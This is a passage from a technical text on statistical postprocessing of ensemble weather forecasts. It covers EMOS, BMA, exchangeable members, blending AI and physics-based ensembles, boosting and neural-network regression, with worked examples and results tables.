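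Later evidence also gives little reason to prefer BMA by default. *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts* (2020) applied both methods to the weather inputs of a wind power forecast and found BMA clearly worse calibrated at 12 hours ahead and slower to compute. BMA's main attraction is that its densities can have several peaks, but most of those for the Washington ensemble had only one. A forecaster who needs to know about days like the one at Packwood may still want BMA, but EMOS is simpler and, on average, performs at least as well for temperature or pressure.

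### When separate weights are worth estimating

Gneiting and colleagues also fitted EMOS with equal coefficients for all five members, so that only the ensemble mean mattered, and the scores were up to 7% worse. When economic forecasts are combined, by contrast, a simple average is often hard to beat. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues describe it as a stylised fact that estimated optimal weights often perform poorly.

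In principle, equal weights are best when the forecasts are equally good and every pair differs by the same amount on average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a version of this for whole distributions. The Washington ensemble met neither condition. Its members differed in accuracy, and three of them were similar NCEP runs, which together received 60% of the total weight under equal weighting.

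The amount of training data matters just as much. *Comments on "Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System"* (Hamill, 2006) responds to a study that applied BMA to 16 Canadian members with 25 to 80 days of training data. On any given day most members had a weight of zero, and the members with the highest weights kept changing. To find out why, Hamill applied BMA to 14 members that were statistically identical by construction, forecasting temperature about 1.5 kilometres above Montreal four days ahead. The table gives CRPS skill scores against climatology.

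| Training data | Separate weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 22 years | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With 40 days of data from one grid point, the algorithm had 40 cases to estimate 14 weights and a width, and it overfitted them. The Washington study also used a 40-day window, but it pooled all the stations in the region, which for pressure gave it roughly 6,000 pairs to estimate 8 coefficients.

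For small samples, Hamill suggests ignoring the correlations and making each weight proportional to 1/sₖ², where sₖ is the member's RMSE in training. The five Packwood members would then get nearly equal weights, between 0.17 and 0.22. This is safe because it hardly matters how the weight is divided among near-identical members. But it doesn't correct for one centre having three members, so it would lose part of the gain that the Washington study found.

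With enough data, even a much poorer source can be worth including. In *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members*, Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting added 80 members from a newer ensemble to the eight the university was running by 2007, and forecast temperature 24 hours ahead.

| Mean CRPS (°C) | Raw | After BMA |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-member ensemble | 1.96 | 1.55 |
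| 80-member ensemble | 2.84 | 1.76 |
| Both together | 2.64 | 1.48 |

Pooling the eight raw members with the 80 poorer ones gave a much worse forecast than the eight alone, because the poorer members outnumbered them. After weighting, the combined forecast was the best of all those compared.

The 80 members were exchangeable, so they shared one weight. Sharing coefficients within an ensemble also suits EMOS when each weather service supplies a whole ensemble. *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (2020) does this to combine a regional ensemble, COSMO, with ECMWF's global one. Its equation has one coefficient for each ensemble's mean and one for each ensemble's spread, so it can allow for one ensemble's spread being more informative than the other's.

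### Missing members and changed models

An ensemble from several sources is often missing members. In 2006, at least one of the eight Washington members was missing in 16% of the temperature cases. Leaving all such cases out of the training data would waste a lot of information, and the forecaster still has to issue a forecast on days when a member is missing.

BMA handles a missing member easily, because the forecaster can drop that member's kernel and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Fraley and colleagues compared this with filling in the missing forecast from the other members and with refitting the model on only the available members. The CRPS for temperature in 2006 was 1.72 or 1.73 °C in every case, so they recommend rescaling as the simplest option.

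In EMOS, dropping a missing member's term without refitting the equation can cause a large error. If the member has a coefficient of 0.3 and would have forecast 1,010 mb, omitting its term lowers the pressure forecast by about 300 mb. The cleanest solution is to refit the equation without that member, which takes little computing. The alternative is to estimate the missing forecast. Fraley and colleagues give the example of 4 July 2007 at Seattle–Tacoma Airport, when only three of the eight members were available, with forecasts of 25.8, 27.6 and 25.9 °C. A regression on those three, fitted to the previous 30 days, gave values between 25.2 and 26.7 °C for the other five.

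The forecaster should calculate S² before filling in missing members. The three available members have a variance of 1.02. Replacing the five missing members with the mean of those three would reduce S² to 0.29, and the EMOS distribution could become too narrow on a day when the forecaster has less information than usual.

Some gaps are predictable because regional models stop at shorter lead times than global ones. The reference method in *"The Simplest Idea One Can Have" for Seamless Forecasts with Postprocessing* (2024) uses a regional model, ECMWF's deterministic run and the mean of ECMWF's ensemble up to 36 hours ahead. From there to 84 hours it uses only the two ECMWF predictors, and after that only the ensemble mean. Each range of lead times needs its own coefficients, because when a member drops out, its weight has to be redistributed among the others.

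A changed model is more dangerous than a missing one because its forecasts keep arriving and look normal. The Washington ensemble changed several times a year, which is one reason Raftery and colleagues preferred a short training window. Even so, 20 days after an upgrade, half of a 40-day window still comes from the old version. The other members' coefficients can also become wrong, because they depend on how those members correlate with the one that changed. If reforecasts from the new version exist, the forecaster can refit all the coefficients at once. Otherwise, it is safest to treat the upgraded member as missing until a few weeks of new data are available from across the region.

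## Using the mean and spread of interchangeable members

The numbering of exchangeable members is arbitrary, so a regression can only use summaries that don't depend on it, usually the ensemble mean x̄ and the ensemble variance S². The regression then has four coefficients, however many members there are.

### What exchangeability means

Members x₁, …, xₘ are exchangeable if, for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to m,

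(xπ(1), …, xπ(m), y) has the same joint distribution as (x₁, …, xₘ, y).

Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, define exchangeability for the members alone. For regression, the definition must also include the observation y, because two members could have the same distribution while one follows the weather more closely. Members that are exchangeable in this sense all have the same mean, variance and correlation with y, and every pair of members has the same correlation.

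Exchangeability among members is a much weaker property than calibration, which also requires the observation to be exchangeable with the members. An ensemble that is 3 °C too warm every day and has far too little spread can still have exchangeable members.

Exchangeable members don't have to be independent. Over a year, all 50 members are warm in July and cold in January, so they are strongly correlated. Bröcker and Kantz start from the usual assumption that each day's members are independent draws from a distribution that depends on the state of the forecasting system. They show that pooling different days generally destroys independence but preserves exchangeability. Training data always pool many days, so a regression can rely on exchangeability but generally not on independence.

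According to Fraley and colleagues, most global ensembles of their time had interchangeable members, including those of ECMWF and its American counterpart NCEP. They say the same of ensembles started from an ensemble Kalman filter, which keeps a set of model states and updates each with new observations. However, an ensemble from a single centre can have members that are not interchangeable. In *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model*, Courbariaux, Barbillon and colleagues (2019) give the example of the Canadian ensemble, whose odd- and even-numbered members came from different versions of the model.

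They suggest ranking the members among themselves each day and counting how often member k comes lowest, second lowest and so on. If the members are exchangeable, each should occupy each rank about equally often, and a chi-squared test shows whether the departures are too large to be chance. With 20 members and a year of independent days, each count should be about 18, give or take 4. The test can reveal a member that runs persistently warm or one that is often an outlier. It doesn't use the observations, so it can't reveal a member that is merely more accurate than the rest. Knowing how the centre builds the ensemble is therefore at least as useful. If the members fall into two kinds, the forecaster can treat each kind as an exchangeable group.

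### Why the coefficients should be equal

Suppose that a forecaster has found the best possible coefficients b₁, …, bₘ for exchangeable members, and that they differ. Let L(b₁, …, bₘ) be the expected loss on new days, with the other coefficients fixed. Shuffling the coefficients among the members has the same effect as relabelling the members, so it leaves L unchanged. Now average the coefficients over all m! orderings. Each one becomes b̄, the mean of the original set. If the loss is convex, the loss at an average is no greater than the average of the losses:

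L(b̄, …, b̄) ≤ (1/m!) Σπ L(bπ(1), …, bπ(m)) = L(b₁, …, bₘ).

Equal coefficients are therefore at least as good as the set assumed to be best. The sum b̄x₁ + … + b̄xₘ equals bx̄, where b = mb̄, so the centre of the distribution depends on the members only through their mean.

Suppose the errors of two members each have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and their correlation is 0.5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, in either order, give an error variance of 4 × (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 3.64, whereas equal weights give 3.00.

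The argument applies to the usual ways of fitting EMOS. Squared error is convex in the centre of the distribution, and so are the logarithmic score and the CRPS of a normal distribution with a given width. The second derivative of the CRPS with respect to the centre is 2φ(u)/σ, which is always positive. Relabelling the members does not change S², so the same c and d work for every ordering.

The inequality is about expected loss on new days. On the training days, separate coefficients always fit at least as well as equal ones, because the optimiser has more freedom, and this is how a forecaster can be misled. Suppose that the members and the observation are jointly normal and the days independent. Least squares with p predictors and n training days then has an expected squared error on new days of

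(1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − p − 2)

times the error with the true coefficients. With 60 days and 50 separate members, the factor is 7.4, so the typical error is 2.7 times as large as it should be. With 60 days and the ensemble mean as the only predictor, the factor is 1.03.

With enough training data, giving interchangeable members separate weights does not make the forecasts worse, but it does not improve them either and takes longer to compute. Fraley and colleagues repeated their test with 80 exchangeable members and eight distinguishable ones, this time treating all 88 as distinguishable in Bayesian model averaging (BMA). The weights of the 80 members fluctuated from day to day for no physical reason, but their sum hardly changed, and the mean CRPS was 1.48 °C either way. The test used about 14,000 training cases, pooled from several hundred stations over 30 days. Hamill's experiment with 14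 identical members had only 40 cases, and separate weights clearly harmed its forecasts.

Forecasters can also fit a model with few coefficients separately at each station, so that it accounts for local effects such as those of a valley or headland. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) applied EMOS and quantile regression to ECMWF's 50-member physics-based and AI forecasts of wind speed. EMOS could be fitted to each station's own data, while quantile regression, which has more coefficients, seemed to work best when fitted to data pooled from clusters of stations. According to the study, this could explain the difference in skill between the two methods.

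### The four-coefficient model

For exchangeable members, the EMOS distribution becomes

N(a + bx̄, c + dS²).

Gneiting and colleagues proposed this version for ensembles whose members can't be told apart. For the Washington ensemble, whose members can be told apart, it was up to 7% worse than using a separate coefficient for each member. The coefficients a and b work as they do for a single forecast, and c and d as they do in the full EMOS model. If d is near zero, the ensemble contributes only its mean. If c is near zero, the standard deviation is roughly √d times the ensemble's, so the distribution becomes extremely narrow when the members agree closely. If both are positive, c keeps the distribution from becoming that narrow.

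Suppose an invented station has a = 0.5, b = 0.95, c = 1.0 and d = 1.2, and its five members have a mean of 8 °C on each of two days. The centre is then 0.5 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.1 °C on both days. On the first day the members forecast 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 °C, so S² = 2.5 and the variance is 1.0 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 4.0. On the second day they forecast 7.6, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4 °C, so S² = 0.1 and the variance is 1.12. The table also shows the results of two simpler rules with the same average variance over the two days.

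| Rule for the variance | 90% interval, wide ensemble (°C) | 90% interval, tight ensemble (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 + 1.2S² | 4.8 to 11.4 | 6.4 to 9.8 |
| Constant (2.56) | 5.5 to 10.7 | 5.5 to 10.7 |
| Multiple of the spread (1.97S²) | 4.5 to 11.7 | 7.4 to 8.8 |

The ensemble's standard deviation is five times as large on the first day as on the second, but under the full rule the forecast's standard deviation is only 1.9 times as large. The difference still matters to a user, because the chance of a temperature below 5 °C is 6% on the first day and 0.2% on the second.

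Jewson's *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* shows why one coefficient for the width isn't enough. In work from 2003 and 2004, he fitted several models to a year of daily ECMWF temperature forecasts for London Heathrow, using the ensemble's standard deviation S as the measure of spread. A model with width σ = S did worse than a plain regression with constant width, and at short lead times even worse than climatology, because the ensemble was too narrow. A model with σ = δS, with δ estimated from data, also did worse than the plain regression. δ had to exceed one to raise the average width, but this also amplified the day-to-day changes in width, which needed reducing in his data. Only a model with both a constant and a multiple of S did better than the plain regression.

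Jewson derives from this a test for any method of correcting the spread. If the spread carried no information, the method should ignore it and rely on past errors. The four-coefficient model would do so, because d would go to zero.

### Variance, standard deviation or mean absolute difference

S² is the commonest measure of spread in EMOS, but the standard deviation S and the mean absolute difference between members would also do. Courbariaux and colleagues write the latter as

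MD = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

in their account of a rainfall model by Michael Scheuerer, in which the scale of the distribution is a linear function of MD. The three measures respond differently to an outlying member:

| Members (°C) | S² | S | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 15 | 12.5 | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Changing one member's forecast from 10 to 15 °C multiplies S² by 5, S by 2.2 and MD by 2. MD is the least sensitive because it doesn't square the differences. Its lower sensitivity is an advantage for rain, where one member often produces a downpour that the others don't.

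The choice also changes how σ responds to the spread S. With σ² = c + dS², the response is weak when S is small and strengthens as S grows. For example, with c = 1.0 and d = 1.2, raising S from 0 to 0.5 raises σ by 0.14, while raising S from 2.0 to 2.5 raises it by 0.51. With σ = c + dS, both steps raise σ by the same amount. The variance rule has a theoretical basis if the total error is the sum of a part that the ensemble represents and an independent part that it misses, such as the difference between a grid box and a station, because the two variances then add up.

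The choice probably matters little for temperature. In Jewson's fits, σ varied from day to day by only 5% to 20% of its average, and the two rules give almost the same curve over such a narrow range. A forecaster with enough data can fit both and compare the scores.

The forecaster must define the chosen measure the same way in training and in use. Gneiting, in his review for ECMWF, divides the sum of squares by m instead of m − 1. If the ensemble size stays the same, d compensates for the difference. But if the training data are 11-member reforecasts, dividing by m makes the variance of a 50-member live ensemble about 8% too large relative to the training variances. The 1/m² in MD causes the same problem.

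### How sampling noise weakens the effect of the spread

S² is only an estimate of the variance that an infinitely large ensemble would have. If the m members are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ², the variance of S² is 2σ⁴/(m − 1), so its typical error is 71% of σ² with 5 members and 20% with 51.

This is the noise that makes the slope too low when an analyst plots squared error against S². Statisticians call the effect regression dilution. In a reliable ensemble, the slope of the squared error (corrected for ensemble size) on S² would be 1 if S² were exact. With noise it becomes

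λ = Var(σ²) / [Var(σ²) + mean of 2σ⁴/(m − 1)],

where Var(σ²) is the day-to-day variance of the true σ².

*Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* demonstrates the flattening with 200,000 simulated forecasts that are reliable by construction. In its main setting, the true variance changes from day to day with a standard deviation of 26% of its mean. The formula then gives these slopes:

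| Members | Typical error of S² | Slope λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.11 |
| 11 | 45% | 0.24 |
| 51 | 20% | 0.61 |
| 250 | 9% | 0.89 |

The signal is larger relative to the noise when the true variance varies more. If the standard deviation of the true variance is 82% of its mean, the slope is 0.67 with 11 members and 0.91 with 51.

A forecaster should thus expect a d well below one and a c well above zero from a small ensemble, even a perfect one. These are also the right values for prediction, because the best linear estimate of σ² from a noisy S² is the long-run average plus λ times the departure of S² from that average. Dividing d by λ to undo the dilution would make the forecasts worse, because tomorrow's S² will be just as noisy as those in the training data. The exception is when the live ensemble differs in size from the training one, which the section on correcting members covers.

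The ensemble mean also has sampling error, with variance σ²/m. Its effect is negligible when the forecast signal is strong, but the signal is weak several weeks ahead. If the true mean varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 and the members scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, the right b is 0.20 for 11 members and 0.53 for 51.

### How much the spread is worth

Researchers usually test whether the spread is informative by correlating S² with the squared error of the ensemble mean. Gneiting and colleagues report that, for the Washington ensemble's pressure forecasts from January to June 2000, this correlation was 0.33 for individual forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages over the region.

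Even a perfect forecast of the uncertainty would give a correlation well below 1, so 0.33 is less weak than it looks. Each error is a single random draw and can easily be small on a very uncertain day. If the errors are normal and the forecaster knows the true σ² every day, the correlation between σ² and the squared error is √[v/(2 + 3v)], where v is the variance of σ² divided by its squared mean. This cannot exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58. In the main simulation setting above, it would be 0.17, even with an infinite ensemble. Averaging over many stations removes part of the randomness, which helps to explain the higher daily figure.

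The relation also varies over time. In the 40 training days before the Hope Airport forecast of 25 May 2000, the correlation was only 0.11, and the estimate of d was practically zero. The spread may have been less informative that spring, or 40 days may have been too few to detect its effect, since nearby stations have largely the same error on a given day.

Ensemble spread can be a statistically significant predictor and still improve the forecasts very little. At Heathrow, Jewson found that the coefficient of the spread differed significantly from zero at lead times of up to ten days. But the improvement over a forecast distribution of constant width was tiny, and it was not statistically significant on new data. The ensemble mean was far more useful than the spread at every lead time, and letting the coefficients vary with the season improved the forecasts much more than including the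 spread did.

As the example of settled and unsettled days showed, accounting for daily changes in uncertainty improves the average CRPS only slightly. If the forecast standard deviation is wrong by a small fraction δ, the expected score rises by a fraction of about δ²/4. When the true σ varies by 20% around its average, replacing it with a constant therefore raises the score by about 1%, and a real ensemble can recover only part of that. Jewson's data cover one station, one year and a version of the ECMWF ensemble more than 20 years old, so his finding may not hold for mountain stations, for wind or for today's model. But it suggests that d will add little wherever the uncertainty is nearly the same every day, the ensemble is small, or most of the error comes from local effects that the members share.

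However, there is little reason to leave out the spread, since it adds only one coefficient and matters most on the rare days when the members disagree far more than usual.

### Ensembles made of several groups

When an ensemble mixes exchangeable members with others that can be told apart, the relabelling argument applies within each group, so each group gets one coefficient for its mean. For the ECMWF system of 2014, with its high-resolution run x_H, control run x_C and 50 perturbed members with mean x̄ and variance S², Gneiting gives a model equivalent to

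N(a + b_H x_H + b_C x_C + b_E x̄, c + dS²).

The model has 6 coefficients, whereas it would have 55 if every run had its own. In the last term of the centre, he uses the sum of the 50 members instead of their mean, so his coefficient is one fiftieth of b_E. In the present ECMWF system, the term for x_H drops out.

The control is more accurate than any single perturbed member, but it may still need little weight in a regression where the other predictor is the mean of all 50. If the control's errors have a standard deviation of 2.0 °C, the mean's errors have one of 1.8 °C, and the correlation between them is 0.9, the best weight for the control is zero.

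BMA follows the same principle. Fraley and colleagues give all members of an exchangeable group the same weight, bias correction and kernel width. For the 2014 system the weights must satisfy

w_H + w_C + 50w_E = 1.

The fitting procedure changes in two ways. The forecaster pools the training data from a group's members to fit one common regression, and the algorithm averages the members' estimated probabilities of being best before updating their shared weight. The combined Washington ensemble of 88 members then needs only nine distinct weights.

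When several centres each supply an ensemble, the forecaster also has to decide what counts as spread. The variance within each group leaves out the disagreement between centres, which can be the clearest sign of an uncertain day. Courbariaux and colleagues include both in one model. They assume that on each day every ensemble tries to estimate the same hidden quantity Z, which stands for the state of the atmosphere. A member k of ensemble e is

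xₑₖ = aₑ + bₑZ + cₑεₑₖ,

where aₑ and bₑ describe the ensemble's bias, cₑ its excess or lack of dispersion, and the εₑₖ are independent normal errors whose common variance changes from day to day. The observation is a₀ + Z plus an error with that same variance. An extra ensemble adds only three coefficients. The resulting predictive distribution is a Student distribution, similar to the normal one but with heavier tails. Its centre is a weighted combination of the ensemble means, and its width depends on the spread within and between the ensembles.

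They applied the model to Canadian, American and European forecasts for five river basins in Quebec, one to nine days ahead. The results were much better calibrated than the raw ensembles and generally sharper. But the model's simplicity depends on a strong assumption. It has no term for an error that all members of an ensemble share on a given day, and such errors are common when the members come from the same weather model. A grouped EMOS makes no assumption about how the members' errors arise, but it needs enough data to estimate each group's coefficient.

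### Blending AI and physics-based ensembles

Weather services also combine ensembles by averaging their probabilities, without a joint regression. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested what an AI ensemble adds to such a blend. They used the Met Office's postprocessing software and forecasts of midnight temperature at sites across the United Kingdom, with October 2024 for training and November 2024 to January 2025 for evaluation.

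The main ingredients were three ensembles:

- MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's regional physics-based ensemble, with a grid of about 2 kilometres. Its 18 members came from six successive hourly runs of three members each. They were thus only approximately exchangeable, but each run had equal weight.
- IFS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with 50 members.
- AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, also with 50 members.

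For each ensemble, the software computed the fraction of members above each of 41 thresholds from −10 to 30 °C. The blend was a weighted average of these fractions. In blends of two ensembles, the one with the better CRPS at each lead time had a weight of 80% and the other had a weight of 20%.

MOGREPS-UK was more accurate than AIFS-CRPS from day one to day four and less accurate on day five. The blend of the two was more accurate than either at every lead time. The same was true for wind speed and in a separate test on July 2025 data.

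An identity for the CRPS explains how adding a poorer forecast can help. If the blend has the distribution function F = Σ wᵢFᵢ, with weights that sum to one, then

CRPS(F, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, y) − Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼ ∫ (Fᵢ(z) − Fⱼ(z))² dz.

The first term is the weighted average of the separate scores. The second, the diversity term, grows as the distributions differ more and can only lower the score. Suppose the better ensemble scores 1.00 and the other 1.30, with a weighted average of 1.06. If the diversity term is 12% of the blend's score, the blend scores 1.06/1.12 = 0.95, which is 5% better than the better ensemble alone.

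The table gives the measured diversity two days ahead.

| Blend | Diversity term, as a share of the blend's CRPS |
|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS | about 12% |
| MOGREPS-UK and IFS | about 11% |
| IFS and AIFS-CRPS | about 9% |

The AI ensemble therefore added little that a second physics-based ensemble would not have added. The two blends with MOGREPS-UK had nearly the same CRPS, and the blend of the two ECMWF ensembles was worse at almost every lead time. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues attribute this partly to the training of AIFS-CRPS on a reconstruction of past weather made with the IFS. Lower diversity is only part of the reason, because the ECMWF blend also lacked MOGREPS-UK, the most accurate ensemble at most lead times.

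A blend of all three, with weights of 50% for MOGREPS-UK, 30% for IFS and 20% for AIFS-CRPS, had the best scores overall, especially from day two to day five, and its spread matched its errors best. However, its weights are also more even than those of the two-model blends, which may explain some of the advantage that seems to come from adding a third model. The products wᵢwⱼ in the diversity term add up to 0.31 for this blend but only 0.16 for weights of 80% and 20%. Choosing which ensemble to favour using scores from the evaluation period also makes all the blends look slightly better than they are.

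The researchers also fitted the four-coefficient model to AIFS-CRPS and to the Met Office's global ensemble, MOGREPS-G, separately at each site and lead time, with only the 31 days of October as training data. It improved both ensembles at all lead times and by similar amounts, so the AI ensemble needed correction about as much as the physics-based one. A 50/50 blend of the two corrected ensembles was better than a blend of the raw ones. Applying EMOS again to this blend improved it further, mainly at short lead times. A second correction makes sense because averaging two calibrated distributions adds the disagreement between their centres to the width, so the blend tends to be too wide.

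The researchers set the weights by hand. They did not compare the blends with a grouped EMOS, which would estimate the weights from the training data and produce one calibrated distribution in a single step. We don't know whether grouped EMOS would do better with a month of data per site.

### What exchangeability leaves open

Exchangeability restricts how a regression may use the members, but it doesn't limit the regression to their mean and variance. Relabelling the members leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the distribution of y given x₁, …, xₘ can't depend on their order. Bröcker and Kantz show that once the members' values are known, all m! ways of assigning them to the labels are equally likely. The order therefore carries no information, but the full set of sorted values may. A regression could also use the median, the lowest member or the fraction of members below freezing,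 since none of these depends on the order.

If each day's members are independent draws from a normal distribution, their mean x̄ and variance S² contain all the information the members provide about that distribution. Exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee this. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a distribution that is itself random, but that distribution can have any shape. For a finite ensemble, even the independence can fail. For example, if a centre shifts its perturbations so that they add up to zero, the members can still be exchangeable, but each perturbation is determined by the others.

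For rainfall, the mean and spread can miss how many members are dry. Suppose five members forecast 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5 mm on one day, and 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 7.8 mm on another. The mean is 3 mm on both days and the variances are 7.5 and 7.2, so EMOS would issue nearly the same distribution, even though two members are dry on the first day and none on the second. Scheuerer's rainfall model therefore includes the fraction of dry members as a third summary. The shape of the ensemble seems to matter less for temperature. At Heathrow, Jewson found no benefit from replacing the normal distribution with a more flexible one.

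## Adding other weather variables and the full set of members

The regressions so far predict temperature from forecasts of temperature, and wind from forecasts of wind. A weather model also computes cloud, humidity, radiation, soil moisture and the winds aloft, and its errors often depend on them. On a clear, calm night, cold air collects on a valley floor, and a model with smoothed terrain tends to miss this cold air. A forecast of 3 °C may therefore be several degrees too warm under a clear sky but need no correction under an overcast one. A regression can correct these two forecasts differently only if cloud cover is among its predictors.

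Write v₁, …, vₚ for the predictors, whatever they are. The normal distribution N(μ, σ²) then has

μ = b₀ + b₁v₁ + … + bₚvₚ,

log σ = c₀ + c₁v₁ + … + cₚvₚ.

The four-coefficient EMOS model is close to the special case in which μ depends only on the ensemble mean and σ only on the spread. A forecaster can enlarge the input by adding other weather variables, or by keeping the values of all the members instead of reducing them to a mean and a spread.

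### Which predictors to add

*Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Chen, Janke and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set of predictors. They include the ensemble mean and standard deviation of about 20 weather variables, the station's height, latitude and longitude, the height of the model's ground (for temperature) and the time of year. The day of the year t enters as sin(2π(t − 105)/366), which peaks in mid-July and is lowest in mid-January. It has the same value in mid-April and mid-October, so the postprocessing also needs a cosine if the weather model's errors differ between spring and autumn.

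Averages of the forecast over the surrounding area can help too, because a model may predict a storm correctly but place it 20 kilometres from where it hits. The station's latest reading can also help, because it contains information that the weather model did not have when it started.

The benefit of including the spread of each extra variable is less clear. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) reports that neural networks did better with only the means of the extra variables than with both the means and standard deviations. A spread estimated from 20 members is noisy, and a flexible model given dozens of noisy inputs can easily fit patterns that arose by chance.

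### Selecting predictors by boosting

With hundreds of candidates, fitting all the coefficients at once would overfit, and choosing by hand for every station and lead time would take far too long. Messner, Mayr and Zeileis (2016), in *Non-homogeneous boosting for predictor selection in ensemble post-processing*, solve this with boosting, which builds up the equation in small steps. Each predictor and the observation first has its seasonal average subtracted and is then divided by its seasonal standard deviation, so that all the coefficients are on the same scale. The algorithm is:

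1. Set all coefficients to zero.
2. For each training case, calculate how the logarithmic score would respond to a change in μ or log σ. For a normal distribution, the directions of improvement are r = (y − μ)/σ² for μ and s = (y − μ)²/σ² − 1 for log σ. The second is positive when the error was larger than the forecast implied.
3. Find the predictor that correlates most strongly with r, and the one that correlates most strongly with s.
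4. Try moving the first predictor's coefficient in μ by a tenth of its correlation, and separately the second predictor's coefficient in log σ. Keep whichever change improves the score more.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations.

If the algorithm ran for long enough, it would reach the ordinary maximum likelihood fit. Stopping early leaves most coefficients at exactly zero and makes the others smaller. For example, if the only useful predictor has a correlation of 0.9 with the observation and σ stays at 1, its coefficient is 0.09 after one step, 0.59 after ten and 0.87 after 31, and approaches 0.9 with further steps.

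Messner and colleagues choose the number of iterations by cross-validation. They split the training data into ten parts, predict each part with a model fitted to the other nine, and take the number of iterations with the best total score.

They tested the method on minimum and maximum temperatures at five stations in central Europe, one to five days ahead, with 335 candidate predictors from the ECMWF ensemble and the latest observation. For maximum temperature at Vienna airport, 66 hours ahead, cross-validation stopped the algorithm after 31 iterations. The algorithm first selected a version of the maximum temperature forecast averaged over the 12-hour window. About 20 iterations later, it added the spread of the evaporation forecast to the equation for σ. The most obvious predictor, the highest temperature in the window, had little effect because its correlation with the temperature predictor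 already selected was above 0.9. As with the coefficients of near-identical ensemble members, a variable's absence from the equations doesn't show that it is uninformative.

Boosting had a better CRPS than ordinary EMOS at all lead times, though the gain was smaller at longer ones. The error of the central value fell much more at Innsbruck, in an Alpine valley, than at Vienna. When Messner and colleagues refitted the selected predictors without shrinking their coefficients, the central value was about as accurate and the CRPS only slightly worse. So with about 1,550 days of training data, most of the gain came from the extra variables, not from the shrinkage.

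*Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (Lerch, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, on wind gusts. The test uses 12-hour forecasts from the German weather service's 20-member regional ensemble, with training data from 2010 to 2020 and test data from 2021 to 2023. Every model is a linear regression fitted separately at each station, so the last three rows of the table differ only in their inputs. The coverage is for an interval that should contain 90.5% of the observations.

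| Inputs | Mean CRPS (m/s) | Coverage | Interval width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.120 | 67.9% | 3.9 |
| EMOS: mean and spread of gusts | 0.972 | 92.0% | 6.0 |
| Boosting: means and spreads of 55 variables | 0.928 | 89.4% | 5.3 |
| Boosting: the same plus 80 area statistics | 0.878 | 89.5% | 5.0 |

Adding the other weather variables lowers the CRPS by 4.5%, and adding the area statistics lowers it by a further 5.4%. The area statistics are means and standard deviations over blocks of 11 × 11 and 21 × 21 grid points, roughly 25 and 45 kilometres across. They helped most at several stations on the North Sea coast where the 55 local variables had brought no improvement, possibly because the nearest grid point represents those stations poorly.

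The weather service replaced its model in February 2021, so nearly all the test forecasts came from a model that was absent from the training data, but the gains persisted. However, the averages leave out one of the 170 stations, where some methods produced extreme outliers. A linear equation with many terms can produce very large errors when a predictor takes a value far outside its past range.

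### Distributional regression networks

A linear equation adds up the effects of its predictors. If a clear sky lowers the temperature by 1 °C and calm air lowers it by another 1 °C, the equation subtracts 2 °C when both occur, although together they may actually lower it by 5 °C. A forecaster could add the product of the two variables as a predictor, but there are too many possible products to try them all.

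Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, introduced a network that learns such combinations. It became known as the distributional regression network, and later work has built on it heavily. The network has a hidden layer of nodes, each of which calculates

h = max(0, w₀ + w₁v₁ + … + wₚvₚ).

A node outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive, so it can respond to a combination of conditions, such as clear skies and calm winds. The outputs μ and σ are weighted sums of the nodes. Training minimizes the mean CRPS by gradient descent, using the closed form for the normal distribution. Rasp and Lerch trained ten networks from different random starting weights and averaged their μ and σ.

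The same network is used for all stations, so it needs a way to represent local differences. Rasp and Lerch gave each station an embedding, a pair of numbers that start at arbitrary values and change during training along with the network's weights. Two stations with similar forecast errors can get similar pairs, even if they are far apart.

In a network without a hidden layer, an embedding only adds a constant to μ and another to σ for each station, while the slopes stay the same everywhere. With a hidden layer, it can change which nodes are active, and so how strongly the forecast for a station responds to cloud or wind. An embedding cannot be learned for a place without past observations, but the place's height and position can still be used as predictors.

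The test covered 48-hour ECMWF ensemble forecasts of temperature at 499 German stations in 2016. The networks' extra predictors included weather variables, station height, model height and position. Boosting used only the weather variables, since height and position are constant at each station.

| Model | Mean CRPS, trained on 2015 | Mean CRPS, trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
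| EMOS, same coefficients everywhere | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| EMOS, separate for each station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Boosted EMOS, separate for each station | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Linear network, temperature only | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Linear network with embeddings | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Linear network with extra predictors | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Linear network with both | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Hidden layer and extra predictors | 0.90 | 0.86 |
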